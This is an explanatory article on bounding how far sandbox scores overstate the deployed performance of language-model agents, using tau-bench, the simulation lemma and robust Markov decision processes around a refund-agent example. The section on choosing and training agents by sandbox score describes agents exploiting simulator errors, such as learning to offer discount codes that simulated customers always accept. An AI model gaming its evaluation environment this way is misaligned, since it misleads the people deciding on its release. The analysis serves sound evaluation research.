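# Bounding how far simulated evaluations overstate the deployed performance of AI agents

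## The sandbox score, the deployed score and the gap between them

An AI agent is a program that works through a task over many steps by writing messages and using tools. Today it is usually a large language model with some software around it. Before release, developers usually score an agent in a sandbox, a simulated environment in which a simulator (a program or another model) produces the responses that people and tools would otherwise give. In deployment, the agent deals with real users and its actions have real consequences. It may do worse there than in the sandbox, and roboticists, who met the problem first, call the difference the sim-to-real gap. Two families of mathematical model, robust Markov decision processes and their partially observable versions, can be used to bound this gap in advance by calculating the agent's score in the worst environment that the evaluator still considers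 possible. Whether people could rely on such a bound when deciding to release an agent is an open question.

Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle refunds. Each episode is one customer's case and lasts 20 steps. At each step the agent either writes to the customer or calls a tool, for example to look up an order or issue a refund, and then receives a reply. In the sandbox, a language model plays the customer and the tools run on a copy of the order database. When the case closes, a script awards 1 if the right customer got the right refund and 0 otherwise. The agent succeeds in 90% of sandbox episodes, so its sandbox score is 0.90. The retailer wants to know how much lower the score could be with real customers.

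*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop with 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, and includes 115 customer-service tasks. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only the return or the exchange is allowed, the customer will choose whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save. A language model plays the customer from instructions that the agent cannot read. At the end, a script compares the database with the single correct end state and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. The agent scores 1 only if both checks succeed.

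### The task as a decision process

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward rule R that assigns a number to what happens. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Many texts add a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Refund cases end after a fixed number of steps, so a horizon of H = 20 is used instead.

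In an MDP the agent sees the whole state, but a support agent cannot see whether the parcel arrived broken. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds observations and the probability of each observation in each state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for such problems from operations research into AI. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to *τ-bench*, models telephone support as a variant of a POMDP in which the customer also acts. The state includes the customer's account record and the settings of a simulated phone. The agent can look up the account with a tool, but it learns that the phone is in airplane mode only if the customer checks and reports back.

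At step t, the agent acts on its history h = (o₁, a₁, o₂, …, o_t), which is everything it has observed and done so far. Its policy π(a | h) gives the probability of each action after each history. For a language-model agent, the history is roughly the transcript, and the policy is the fixed combination of model, prompt, tool descriptions and sampling settings. If a retailer rewrites the prompt after the evaluation, it deploys a different policy, and the 0.90 score no longer applies.

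### The gap, and the distance between environments

Write J(π) for the expected total reward of policy π over an episode. The refund agent earns nothing until the case closes and then 0 or 1, so its J is just its probability of success. The gap is

gap(π) = J_sandbox(π) − J_deployed(π).

If real customers get the right refund 78% of the time, the gap is 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12, so the sandbox overstated the agent's performance by 12 percentage points. Scores range from 0 to 1, so an agent that scored 0.90 in the sandbox cannot fall by more than 0.90. A bound of 0.90 or more is therefore vacuous, because it holds for any deployment.

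*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap with the same sign. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) takes the absolute value, which suits people who want simulator and robot to agree but discards the direction of the error. Direction matters here because errors can run both ways. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated shoppers understated performance on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones.

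More usefully, Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the "reality gap", a difference between two environments, from the "performance gap", a difference between one policy's scores in them. One can be large while the other is small. Real customers often misspell product names, but this may not affect the score of an agent that searches by order number. If the live refund tool returns "pending" where the sandbox tool returned "done", however, that one-word difference will lead an agent that reads "pending" as a failure to refund the same customer twice. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that perfect replication of the real world is neither achievable nor necessary for successful transfer. An evaluator still needs some measure of the reality gap to bound the performance gap.

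The measure used most below is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For example, if an agent asks for an order number, the simulated customer might supply it with probability 0.95 and a real customer with probability 0.80. The probabilities of supplying it differ by 0.15, as do the probabilities of not supplying it, so the distance is 0.15. In general, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes, which here is (0.15 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.15. If simulated and real replies are drawn in pairs so that they match as often as possible, they match 85% of the time. Any score between 0 and 1 that depends only on this reply therefore has expected values at most 0.15 apart in the two environments.

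The distance depends on how finely the evaluator sorts the outcomes. Suppose real customers give the correct number with probability 0.80, a wrong number with probability 0.12 and no number with probability 0.08, while the corresponding probabilities for the simulated customer are 0.95, 0 and 0.05. The distance over these three outcomes is (0.15 + 0.12 + 0.03) / 2 = 0.15. If the evaluator records only whether the customer gave a number, the probabilities are 0.92 for real customers and 0.95 for the simulated one, and the distance is 0.03. Combining outcomes never increases the distance and can reduce it, so a distance measured on coarse records may be far too small to use in a bound.

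### Where sandbox and deployment part ways

Liu and colleagues sort the causes of the gap by the parts of the decision process: observations, actions, transitions and reward.

Observations differ when the agent receives inputs that it did not receive in the sandbox. For example, customers may write in Chinese when the refund tool accepts only English values. The agent understands the request and picks the right tool, but it fills in the reason for the refund in Chinese, so the call fails. In test results that Liu and colleagues cite, switching from English to Chinese instructions raised the tool-calling error rate of GPT-5 from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B from 5.5% to 46.5%.

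The available actions can differ too. The sandbox has one refund tool, while the live system also still has an older one with nearly the same name. An agent that chooses tools by name can do well in the sandbox but call the wrong tool in the live system.

Transitions cover what happens after the agent acts, including how tools respond and what the customer does next. Tools in the style of *τ-bench* are Python functions that return the same result every time, whereas a live payment service can time out or complete only half of a request. Simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 40% for the simulated customer in the older retail tasks, with 12% critical errors. In their telephone tasks, they reduced these rates to 16% and 6% by tying the customer's behaviour to the state of the simulated phone. Fewer errors do not by themselves make the simulated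 customer resemble real customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 451 people in the simulated customer's place and found the simulations too cooperative.

The reward is another cause of the gap. The sandbox script awards 1 for a correct refund even if the agent never asked the customer to confirm it, which the retailer's rules require. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 in their own scoring may be necessary for a good episode but not sufficient. Zhou and colleagues found the *τ-bench* reward largely unrelated to the quality that people perceived. Liu and colleagues compute the same metric on both sides, so if the retailer runs the same faulty script on live cases, the fault cancels out and the gap understates the harm. Someone has to decide what the deployed score should measure before a bound on it is of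 much use.

The four-way split is a useful checklist, but an evaluator cannot measure four separate losses and add them up, because the causes interact. For example, a timeout produces an unfamiliar observation, which prompts an unusual action, which changes the reward. Liu and colleagues acknowledge such cascades and name tests that reflect real correlations among the causes as an open problem. For a fixed policy, it is simpler to group observations, actions and transitions together and compare the probability of each next observation, given the history and the action just taken, in the two environments. The reward then needs a separate comparison.

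### What more sandbox runs can fix

The 0.90 is itself an estimate. If it comes from 1,000 independent episodes, a 95% confidence interval for the true sandbox score runs from about 0.881 to 0.919. With 100,000 episodes it narrows to between 0.898 and 0.902. The total error splits into two parts:

estimate − J_deployed = (estimate − J_sandbox) + (J_sandbox − J_deployed).

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. The second bracket is the gap, which doesn't depend on the number of episodes. If the true gap is 0.12, running a hundred times as many episodes will give the retailer a more precise score that is still 12 points too high.

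Better statistics help with the first bracket only. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is a guide written for the US standards institute NIST. NIST's summary of the guide, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for the wider population are broader because they allow for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. For the refund agent, they would cover the choice of test cases but not the replacement of a simulated customer with a real one, because the wider population still consists of sandbox cases. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats the faithfulness of the simulation as a validity problem in its own right.

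Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent fixed on the 115 retail tasks of *τ-bench* and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. With three runs per customer model and standard deviations of about 3.4 points at both ends of the range, some of that spread may be noise, though probably not most of it. More runs would make each estimate more precise, but they would not remove the differences caused by the customer model or show which simulated customer's result, if any, to trust.

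### What a usable bound has to do

A worst-case bound guarantees that the gap is at most some number in every environment that satisfies the stated assumptions. The robust value, which is the agent's score in the worst environment of a set, leads to the same kind of guarantee. A confidence interval limits the error due to chance in a sample, and it is easy to combine with a worst-case bound. If the refund agent's gap is at most 0.08 and its sandbox score is above 0.881 with the confidence just described, then its deployed score is above 0.801 with the same confidence.

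A forecast is a best guess about the deployed score, and it can be wrong even when all its assumptions hold. For example, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) sets out a method for using simulated deployments to predict, before release, how a model will behave in use. The predictions were least accurate where the simulated environment matched production poorly. A good forecast may well be more useful to a retailer than a loose bound, but its record comes from past cases and doesn't limit how large the next error can be.

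To be useful in a release decision, a bound should have assumptions the evaluator can check, inputs the evaluator can obtain before release, and a value small enough to change the decision.

Suppose the retailer will release the agent only if its success rate is at least 80%. A bound of 0.08 on the gap is enough to guarantee that rate, as calculated above. A bound of 0.15 guarantees only 75%, even ignoring sampling error, so although it is not vacuous, the retailer cannot use it to decide whether to release the agent.

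Obtaining the inputs for a bound is the harder part. If the bound needs the distance between simulated and real replies at each step, it needs data that doesn't exist until the agent talks to real customers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a similar problem for coding agents, where it can be infeasible to reconstruct the exact state of outside systems, and where running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the evaluation is meant to foresee. NIST (2026), in a report on monitoring, considers measurement after deployment necessary to confirm that a system works as expected, and describes validated methods for it as nascent. Such measurements can show that a bound was wrong, but they come too late to set one before deployment.

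The tests also conflict, because weaker assumptions about real customers are easier to defend but give a larger bound on the gap. An evaluator can get a small bound by assuming that real replies stay within 0.001 of simulated ones, but checking that assumption may take an enormous amount of data.

### Hidden from the agent, hidden from the evaluator

In discussions of POMDPs, "hidden" state normally means state hidden from the agent. In *τ-bench*, the agent can see the database only through its tools, but the people who run the test can read every entry. This kind of hidden state makes the agent's job harder but has little effect on the evaluator's, at least in the sandbox, where the evaluator built the whole environment.

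In deployment, the evaluator loses that view. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed simulated smart-home tasks on physical devices. An advanced simulator had passed all 240 trials with lights, but a camera caught 42 failures, each shorter than a second, that checks of the settled state missed. The retailer has the same problem if its database shows a refund as complete but the customer's bank never received the money.

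The person whose actions are logged sometimes sees more than the evaluator does. For example, human staff might have handled refunds before the agent, and approved them when customers' photographs showed plain damage. The logs kept the text, the decision and the result of a later audit, but not the photographs. Approved refunds in those logs nearly always look sound, so an evaluator might conclude that approval is safe. But an agent that approved refunds without looking at the damage would approve more unsound ones than the staff did. Statisticians call this problem confounding, where a hidden fact influences both the logged action and its outcome. Collecting more logs without photographs would not help the evaluator separate the effect of approval from the staff's judgement, so the evaluator can estimate at best a range of possible deployed scores.

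## From simulator errors at each step to a bound on the whole score

Suppose for now that the retailer knows that, whatever has happened in a case so far and whatever the agent does next, the total variation distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next reply is at most e. The simulation lemma turns this error per step into a bound on the gap over a whole episode. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the lemma in 2002, and it is now a standard result in reinforcement learning. Textbooks usually state it for the states of an MDP. For a language-model agent it is easier to use histories, because the evaluator can read the transcript but may not know the real environment's state.

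### Two episodes side by side

To prove the lemma, imagine a sandbox episode and a real episode running in parallel, with the chance events arranged so that the two match for as long as possible. Probabilists call this a coupling. Both episodes open with the same message from the customer. The agent therefore has the same history in both, its policy gives the same probabilities to each action, and a single random draw can settle what it does in both. The two replies then come from distributions that are at most e apart, so there is a way to draw them in pairs that match with probability at least 1 − e. If they match, the histories are still identical and the same argument applies to the next step. After H steps,

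probability that every reply has matched ≥ (1 − e)^H.

If every reply matches, the two transcripts are the same and so are the scores. If any reply differs, the scores can differ by at most 1. Therefore

gap ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^H.

Nobody has to run the paired episodes. Each episode in a pair, taken alone, has the same distribution as an ordinary sandbox or real episode, so coupling them leaves both expected scores unchanged. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, state more generally that for total scores between 0 and 1, the gap between the expected scores is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of complete episodes. The coupling bounds that distance using only the error per step.

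### How fast the bound grows

The table applies the formula to the refund agent, whose sandbox score is 0.90, and ignores sampling error.

| Steps (H) | Error per step (e) | Bound on the gap | Guaranteed deployed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

Even an error of 0.01 per step, which would take a very good simulated customer, is too large for a retailer that requires 80% success. A bound of 0.08 requires an error per step of at most about 0.004 over 20 steps, or 0.0008 over 100. If every step had the error of 0.15 from the order-number example, the bound over 20 steps would be 0.96, which is too large to be useful.

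The refund agent's score depends entirely on how the case ends, so a mismatch at any step puts the whole point at risk. A score that builds up during the episode is less exposed, because a late mismatch cannot affect points already earned. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a bound for agents that earn up to 1 point at every step. With 20 steps and e = 0.01, their bound is 1.79 points out of 20, or about 9% of the scale rather than 18%.

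For such scores, *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) divides the error at each step into two parts. Response error arises because the simulator responds wrongly in the present situation, and state-displacement error arises because earlier mistakes have led the simulated episode to a different situation. The bound on the displacement error grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, so its sum over an episode grows roughly with the square of the horizon, while the largest possible total grows only in proportion to the horizon.

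### Why a better proof does not help

Bounds this large might simply come from a careless proof, and the older textbook version of the lemma was indeed loose. It uses a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward received t steps from now by γ^t. If each reward is at most 1, the total is at most 1/(1 − γ). The error ε in this version is the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance. When both environments have the same reward rule, the old bound is

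γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the largest possible total is 100 and the old bound is 99. The usual proof works back from later values to earlier ones and adds a fresh error at each step, as if all the probability were still available to misplace. But an episode that has already diverged cannot diverge again. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two distributions, which after t steps is at least (1 − ε/2)^t, the same quantity as in the coupling. Their bound for equal rewards is

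1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)).

For the same numbers, the new bound is 100 − 50.25, or about 49.7. This is half the previous bound, but a gap of half the scale is still very large.

Lobel and Parr also show that this bound cannot be tightened, by constructing two environments in which the agent's expected scores differ by exactly this amount. Each has a good state that gives a reward of 1 at every step and a bad state that gives none. In one environment, the agent stays in the good state forever. In the other, it moves from the good state to the bad one with probability ε/2 at each step and never returns. The pair meets all the lemma's conditions, so any smaller bound would be false.

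The refund agent could have the same problem. Suppose it always succeeds in the sandbox, but the live connection to the payment service drops with probability 0.01 at each step and stays down for the rest of the case. The agent succeeds only if the connection stays up for all 20 steps, which happens with probability 0.99^20, or about 0.82. The gap is about 0.18, which equals the bound.

To get a smaller bound, the evaluator has to know something that rules this case out. For example, the connection might always recover within a step, the agent might rarely use the payment service, or a dropped connection might not affect the score. These are claims about deployment, so they need supporting evidence and can't be derived algebraically.

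### What has to be true for the lemma to apply

The two environments must share observations and actions. If the live system lists an older refund tool that the sandbox lacks, the transcripts differ from the moment the agent reads the list, and the distance there is 1. The same happens if every live message carries a loyalty number and no sandbox message does, even if the agent ignores it. The retailer can remove loyalty numbers before messages reach the agent and apply the lemma to what remains. Removing them only from the measurement would not be valid, because the agent would still read them and might act on them. The opening message must also have the same distribution in both environments, or it counts as an extra step with its own error.

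The bound also requires the deployed agent to follow the same policy as the tested one. A retailer can freeze the prompt and settings, but a supplier may update the model, or the agent may keep notes from one customer to the next and behave differently by its five-hundredth case. Small changes are easy to include in the bound if their size is known. If the deployed agent's action probabilities are also within 0.01 of the tested agent's after every history, there are two chances of a mismatch at each step, and the bound over 20 steps rises from 0.18 to 1 − 0.99^40, or 0.33. In practice, rerunning the evaluation on the new version is probably simpler.

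The lemma applies only if the score has a limited range. If the retailer measured money lost per case and the refund tool capped losses at £500, the bound at e = 0.01 would be about 0.18 × £500, or £91 a case. Without a cap there would be no bound, because a rare mismatch could lose any amount of money.

The proof also assumed that identical transcripts receive identical scores. That assumption fails if the database shows a completed refund but the bank never pays the customer. If the expected score for the same transcript can differ by at most r between sandbox and deployment, the bound becomes 1 − (1 − r)(1 − e)^H. With r = 0.03, the bound rises from 0.18 to 0.21.

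The premise that the evaluator knows e is the hardest to satisfy. The lemma requires a limit on the error after every history and action, including histories nobody has seen. Long transcripts almost never repeat, so the evaluator usually sees only one real reply to each long history, which is very little evidence about the distribution of possible replies. With more conversations, the evaluator can estimate some kinds of average error, but an average puts no useful limit on the largest error.

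The lemma does not require the environment to be Markov in anything the agent can see. The customer may have hidden motives and the payment service a hidden fault, but the lemma uses only the probability of the next reply given the history, which already reflects both.

### Counting only the situations the agent reaches

A large error in a situation the agent never enters cannot affect its score, so a second form of the lemma weights each error by how often the agent enters the situation where it occurs.

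Imagine an episode in which the simulator supplies the first t replies and real customers and tools supply the rest. Let W(t) be the agent's expected score in this mixed episode, so that W(0) is the deployed score and W(H) is the sandbox score. The gap is then the sum of the changes from W(0) to W(1), from W(1) to W(2), and so on up to W(H). Each change comes from replacing one real reply with a simulated one, after a history that arose in the sandbox, so it is at most the average distance between the two replies over such histories. Writing d(h, a) for that distance after history h and action a,

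gap ≤ the sum over steps t = 1, …, H of E_sandbox[d(h_t, a_t)].

This is the history version of a result that Foster and Rakhlin prove for MDPs. Switching the order, so that real replies come first and simulated ones afterwards, gives the same bound but averaged over deployment histories. Sandbox histories are much easier to obtain because the evaluator can generate as many as they like, but they still need to know how real customers and tools would reply to each one.

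The weighted bound can be much smaller than the bound that uses only the largest error. Suppose the refund agent calls the refund tool 0.6 times per case on average, and the distance between live and simulated replies is 0.10 for that call and 0.002 for the other 19.4 steps. The bound that uses only the largest error is 0.88, while the weighted bound is 0.6 × 0.10 + 19.4 × 0.002, or about 0.10. The weighted bound is just small enough to guarantee 80% success before allowing for sampling error.

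The weighted bound still counts every difference between replies as if it might decide the case. But each change from W(t − 1) to W(t) equals the difference in the expected final score, which is zero for harmless differences such as misspelt product names. Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, uses this idea to relax his definition of simulator error, counting a wrong prediction only by its effect on expected future reward. This measure is more sensible but harder to obtain, because it requires knowing how well the agent does after each possible reply.

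### How one wrong situation can be enough

Jiang also shows that the number of errors is a poor guide to their importance. In his example, an agent on a grid tries to reach a star behind a row of obstacles with one gate in it. The episode ends if the agent runs into an obstacle. The simulator is correct except that it has an obstacle in place of the gate. It is wrong about only one combination of state and action, yet it is useless for finding the star because every route fails in it. The agent must try the obstacles one by one in the real environment, as it would with no simulator, and the number of real attempts grows with the size of the grid.

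This result is about learning a good policy when the simulator understates what is possible. For an evaluator, the reverse error is the dangerous one. If the simulator has a gate where the real environment has an obstacle, an agent that heads for the gate scores 1 in the simulator and 0 in reality.

The refund agent's equivalent is a tool call that always works in the sandbox but always fails in the live system because somebody has renamed a field. If every successful case needs that call, the gap is the whole 0.90. Yet only one reply in 20 is wrong, so the average error is 0.05 per step, and a report that the simulator is 95% accurate would sound reassuring. The weighted lemma still gives a large bound, because its sum includes a distance of 1 at a step that nearly every case reaches. But it helps only if somebody has compared that reply with the live one.

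More sandbox runs won't reveal the simulator's error. *Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2022) tested four training methods on a two-step simulator that never led to one of its four final states, although the real environment could. Each method had 20,000 interactions. Two methods that learned by playing ordinary episodes never reached the missing state, so they could not estimate its value. Only the paper's own method, which queried the simulator from every state and planned for the worst allowed error, found the safest policy at every size of error tested.

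Jiang's remedy is an algorithm that repeatedly finds the best policy in the simulator, runs it in the real environment, and corrects the simulator where the results disagree. Under certain conditions, the number of real episodes needed depends on how many situations the simulator models incorrectly rather than on the total number of situations. Li and colleagues object that collecting data in the real environment is often too risky. A retailer deciding whether to release an agent faces this risk, although it might accept it for a few small refunds under supervision.

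### Choosing an agent by its sandbox score

So far the agent has been fixed in advance. In practice, developers try many prompts and models and release the one with the highest sandbox score, which tends to widen the gap.

Part of the effect is luck. Suppose 20 versions of the refund agent all have a true sandbox score of 0.90, and each runs on 1,000 episodes. The best result will be about 0.918 on average because it is the highest of 20 noisy estimates. Running the winner again on fresh episodes removes this excess.

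Fresh sandbox episodes do not remove the rest of the overstatement. Suppose instead that all 20 versions would succeed in 78% of real cases, but their gaps differ because some suit the simulated customer better than others. If the gaps are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.04, the sandbox is fair on average, but the version with the highest sandbox score will have an average gap of about 0.075. By choosing that version, the retailer selects for simulator errors that favour the agent, and unlimited sandbox runs would only identify that version more reliably.

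Training on the sandbox score can do this much more strongly, because training changes the agent's behaviour rather than choosing among a few existing versions. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that a powerful optimiser will inevitably exploit even tiny simulator errors. For example, a simulated customer might accept any outcome once the agent offers a discount code. An agent trained with this customer will learn to offer codes, but real customers may take the code and still want a refund.

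The bound that uses the largest error limits the error after every history and action, so it holds unchanged for every policy, however the developer selected or trained the one that is released. If e is at most 0.01 everywhere, no amount of training in the sandbox can push the gap over 20 steps above 0.18.

The weighted bound also holds for every policy, but the weights have to come from the policy that will be released. Suppose the old refund agent offered a discount code in 2% of cases, and the distance between real and simulated reactions to the offer is 0.5. The offer adds 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the old agent's bound. If the newly trained agent offers a code in 60% of cases, the offer adds 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 to its bound. A retailer who reused the old figure would understate the offer's contribution by 0.29.

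Dann and colleagues show that if no situation comes up more than κ times as often with the new agent as in the data, the new agent's weighted error is at most κ times the error measured on those data. In the discount example, κ is at least 30, so even a small measured error can give a vacuous bound. If the new agent reaches a situation missing from the data, no finite κ exists, so there is no guarantee.

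Results about training often bound the agent's regret instead, which is how far it falls short of the best possible agent in the real environment. Lobel and Parr show that the regret of an agent trained to be the best in a simulator is at most twice the bound for a fixed policy. The bound doubles because the simulator may overstate the score of the agent that does best in it and understate the score of the agent that would really have been best. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, prove a weighted version for simulators that compress each history into a summary, provided the summary keeps everything relevant to the reward. Their bound adds the simulator's errors in the situations that each of these two agents would reach. The retailer's release decision depends only on how well the chosen agent will do, so the factor of two does not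 apply.

Dann and colleagues also describe the worst possible policy for a given simulator. They imagine an agent whose reward at each step equals the simulator's error in the situation it has reached. Under a smoothness condition, the gap for every policy is at most a constant times the highest total reward such an agent could earn in the real environment. An evaluator could in principle train this agent and use its total to calculate a bound that holds whichever policy is later selected. But calculating the agent's reward requires comparing simulated responses with real ones in every situation it reaches, including those no one has yet observed.

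## Robust Markov decision processes: scoring an agent against a set of possible environments

Many mismatched replies lower the agent's score by much less than the full point that the simulation lemma allows for, because the agent can ask again, retry a tool or pass the case to a colleague. In a robust Markov decision process, the evaluator specifies a set of possible transition rules instead of a single one and calculates how much the worst permitted mismatch would lower the score at each step. For the same limit on simulator error, the resulting bound on the gap between simulated and deployed performance is never larger than the lemma's and is sometimes much smaller.

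### The uncertainty set and the robust value

The uncertainty set U is the collection of environments that the evaluator treats as possible. For the refund agent, U might contain every environment in which the distribution of each next reply is within total variation distance 0.01 of the simulated one. Theorists imagine an opponent called nature, who knows the agent's policy and picks the environment in U where the agent does worst. The agent's expected score there is its robust value,

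J_robust(π) = the minimum of J_P(π) over all environments P in U,

where J_P(π) is the expected score in environment P. If the deployment is one of the environments in U, the deployed score cannot be lower than the robust value, so

gap(π) ≤ J_sandbox(π) − J_robust(π).

U alone cannot give a smaller bound, because the environment in U where the agent scores lowest has exactly this gap. The hard parts are choosing a set that contains the deployment and calculating the minimum.

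Operations researchers have studied decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities since the 1970s. The standard modern treatments are Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with the first efficient methods for finding the worst-case probabilities in several kinds of uncertainty set. His main contribution was to prove that a step-by-step calculation gives the robust value if the set is rectangular, meaning that the error in one situation doesn't restrict the possible errors in others.

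Most of this literature is about finding the policy with the highest robust value. Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, prove that a policy optimised for the simulator alone can do as badly in the worst environment as a random policy. An evaluator has an easier job than a developer, because the agent is already fixed and the evaluator only has to find the environment in the set where it does worst.

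### Solving nature's problem one reply at a time

Let V(h) be the agent's expected final score from history h onwards if nature does its worst. When the case closes, V(h) is simply the score. Before that, the robust Bellman equation gives

V(h) = Σ_a π(a | h) × min over p in U(h, a) of Σ_o p(o) V(h, a, o),

where U(h, a) is the set of distributions that nature may use for the next reply o after history h and action a. The evaluator starts at the end of the case and works backwards. Averaging V over the possible opening messages then gives the robust value. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation for calculating a policy's expected score.

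The minimum expected score is easy to find for a total variation ball, which contains every distribution within distance e of the simulated one. It occurs when probability e moves from the reply that leaves the agent best placed to the reply that leaves it worst placed. If the best reply has probability of at least e, the expected score falls by e × (V_best − V_worst). If it has less, the rest comes from the next best reply.

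Suppose the agent calls the refund tool. In the sandbox, the tool returns "done" with probability 0.95 and "pending" with probability 0.05. The agent then succeeds with probability 0.95 after "done" and 0.70 after "pending", so its average chance of success is 0.9375. The sandbox tool never times out, but a timeout would leave the agent a 0.40 chance of success. With e = 0.01, the worst case moves 0.01 of probability from "done" to a timeout, which lowers the average by 0.01 × (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.0055, to 0.932. The algorithm in *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) can do this calculation quickly even with many possible replies, because its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of possible next states.

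Now take the whole case, with 20 steps and e = 0.01. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every sandbox case stays on track through all 20 replies, and that the agent then makes the right final decision with probability 0.90. If the worst reply at any step makes failure certain, each step multiplies the agent's chance of success by 0.99, so the robust value is

0.90 × 0.99^20 ≈ 0.74.

The bound on the gap is 0.16, slightly below the lemma's 0.18, because a tenth of the cases that nature diverts would have failed anyway.

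Suppose instead that the worst reply always leaves the agent with 80% of the chance it would otherwise have had. Nature still diverts 1% of the probability at each step, but each step now multiplies the chance of success by 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.998, and

0.90 × 0.998^20 ≈ 0.865.

This figure includes cases that nature diverts more than once, which keep 64% of their chance after two diversions, 51% after three, and so on. The bound on the gap is now 0.035. Subtracting this from 0.881, the lower end of the confidence interval for the sandbox score, gives a guaranteed deployed score of about 0.846, above the 0.80 the retailer requires.

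### The assumption behind the smaller bound

Both calculations limit simulator error to 0.01. The guarantee rises from 0.74 to 0.865 because the second calculation also assumes that no reply nature can select leaves the agent with less than 80% of its previous chance of success. If the evaluator has overlooked a kind of reply that ruins the case and can occur at any step, the guarantee returns to 0.74.

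Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, make the same point in general form. They compare the robust value with a cruder lower bound, calculated by subtracting from each step's reward a penalty proportional to the simulator's error at that step. For the refund agent the penalty is 0.01 per step, so the cruder bound is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. They prove that the robust value is never lower than this bound. They consider the penalty too cautious because it is set as if there were a state with the best possible future that the agent could reach from anywhere, which is rarely true.

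The retailer can partly support the 80% assumption by inserting timeouts, garbled replies and angry messages at each stage in the sandbox and counting how often the agent still succeeds. These tests cover only the faults someone thinks to insert, so limits built into the live system are probably better evidence. If the payment service rejects a second refund for the same order, for example, no misleading reply can cause a double payment, however inaccurate the sandbox is.

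### What each kind of set lets nature do

Evaluators can measure an environment's distance from the sandbox in several ways, and the choice of measure determines how the worst-case environment can differ from the sandbox. The table applies four of these measures to the refund tool's reply, where the sandbox average was 0.9375.

| Set and size | What nature may do | Replies the sandbox never produces | Worst average |
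|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination, 0.01 | Replace 1% of replies, taken at random, with any others | Allowed | 0.9321 |
| Total variation, 0.01 | Move 1% of the probability from the best replies to the worst | Allowed | 0.9320 |
| Kullback-Leibler, 0.0002 | Make the sandbox's own replies more or less common | Excluded | 0.9364 |
| Wasserstein, 0.01 | Move probability if amount × distance totals at most 0.01 | Allowed if close enough | 0.9250 |

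The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the real distribution p from the simulated distribution q is the sum of p(o) log(p(o)/q(o)) over all replies o. The table uses a limit of 0.0002 because Pinsker's inequality then guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.01. Under this limit, nature can raise the probability of "pending" from 5% to about 5.4%, but it cannot produce a timeout, because the sandbox never does and the divergence is infinite when q(o) is zero and p(o) is not. No KL set around the sandbox, however large, therefore contains a deployment in which the tool sometimes times out. The chi-square distance, another common choice, has the same limitation because it divides by q(o).

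A KL set therefore gives a smaller bound partly by ruling out the errors that sandbox tests are least likely to reveal. Such a set makes more sense in the setting Iyengar had in mind, where q is estimated from records of the real system and the set is a confidence region around that estimate. A language model playing the customer assigns almost every sentence some tiny probability, so the divergence is finite but not small. If real customers use some phrase in 1% of replies and the simulated customer uses it once in a trillion, that phrase alone adds about 0.23 to the divergence, more than a thousand times the limit in the table.

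A Wasserstein set limits how much probability nature can move, weighted by how far it moves, so the evaluator has to supply the distances between replies. In the table, "done" is 0.2 from "pending" and 1 from a timeout, so nature can move 0.05 of the probability to "pending" but only 0.01 to a timeout, and the move to "pending" does more harm. Wasserstein sets suit robots, where a slightly heavier arm lands in a slightly different place. They suit text less well, because a distance based on wording would treat the harmful change from "done" to "pending" as small, while a distance based on consequences would require the evaluator to know the consequences already.

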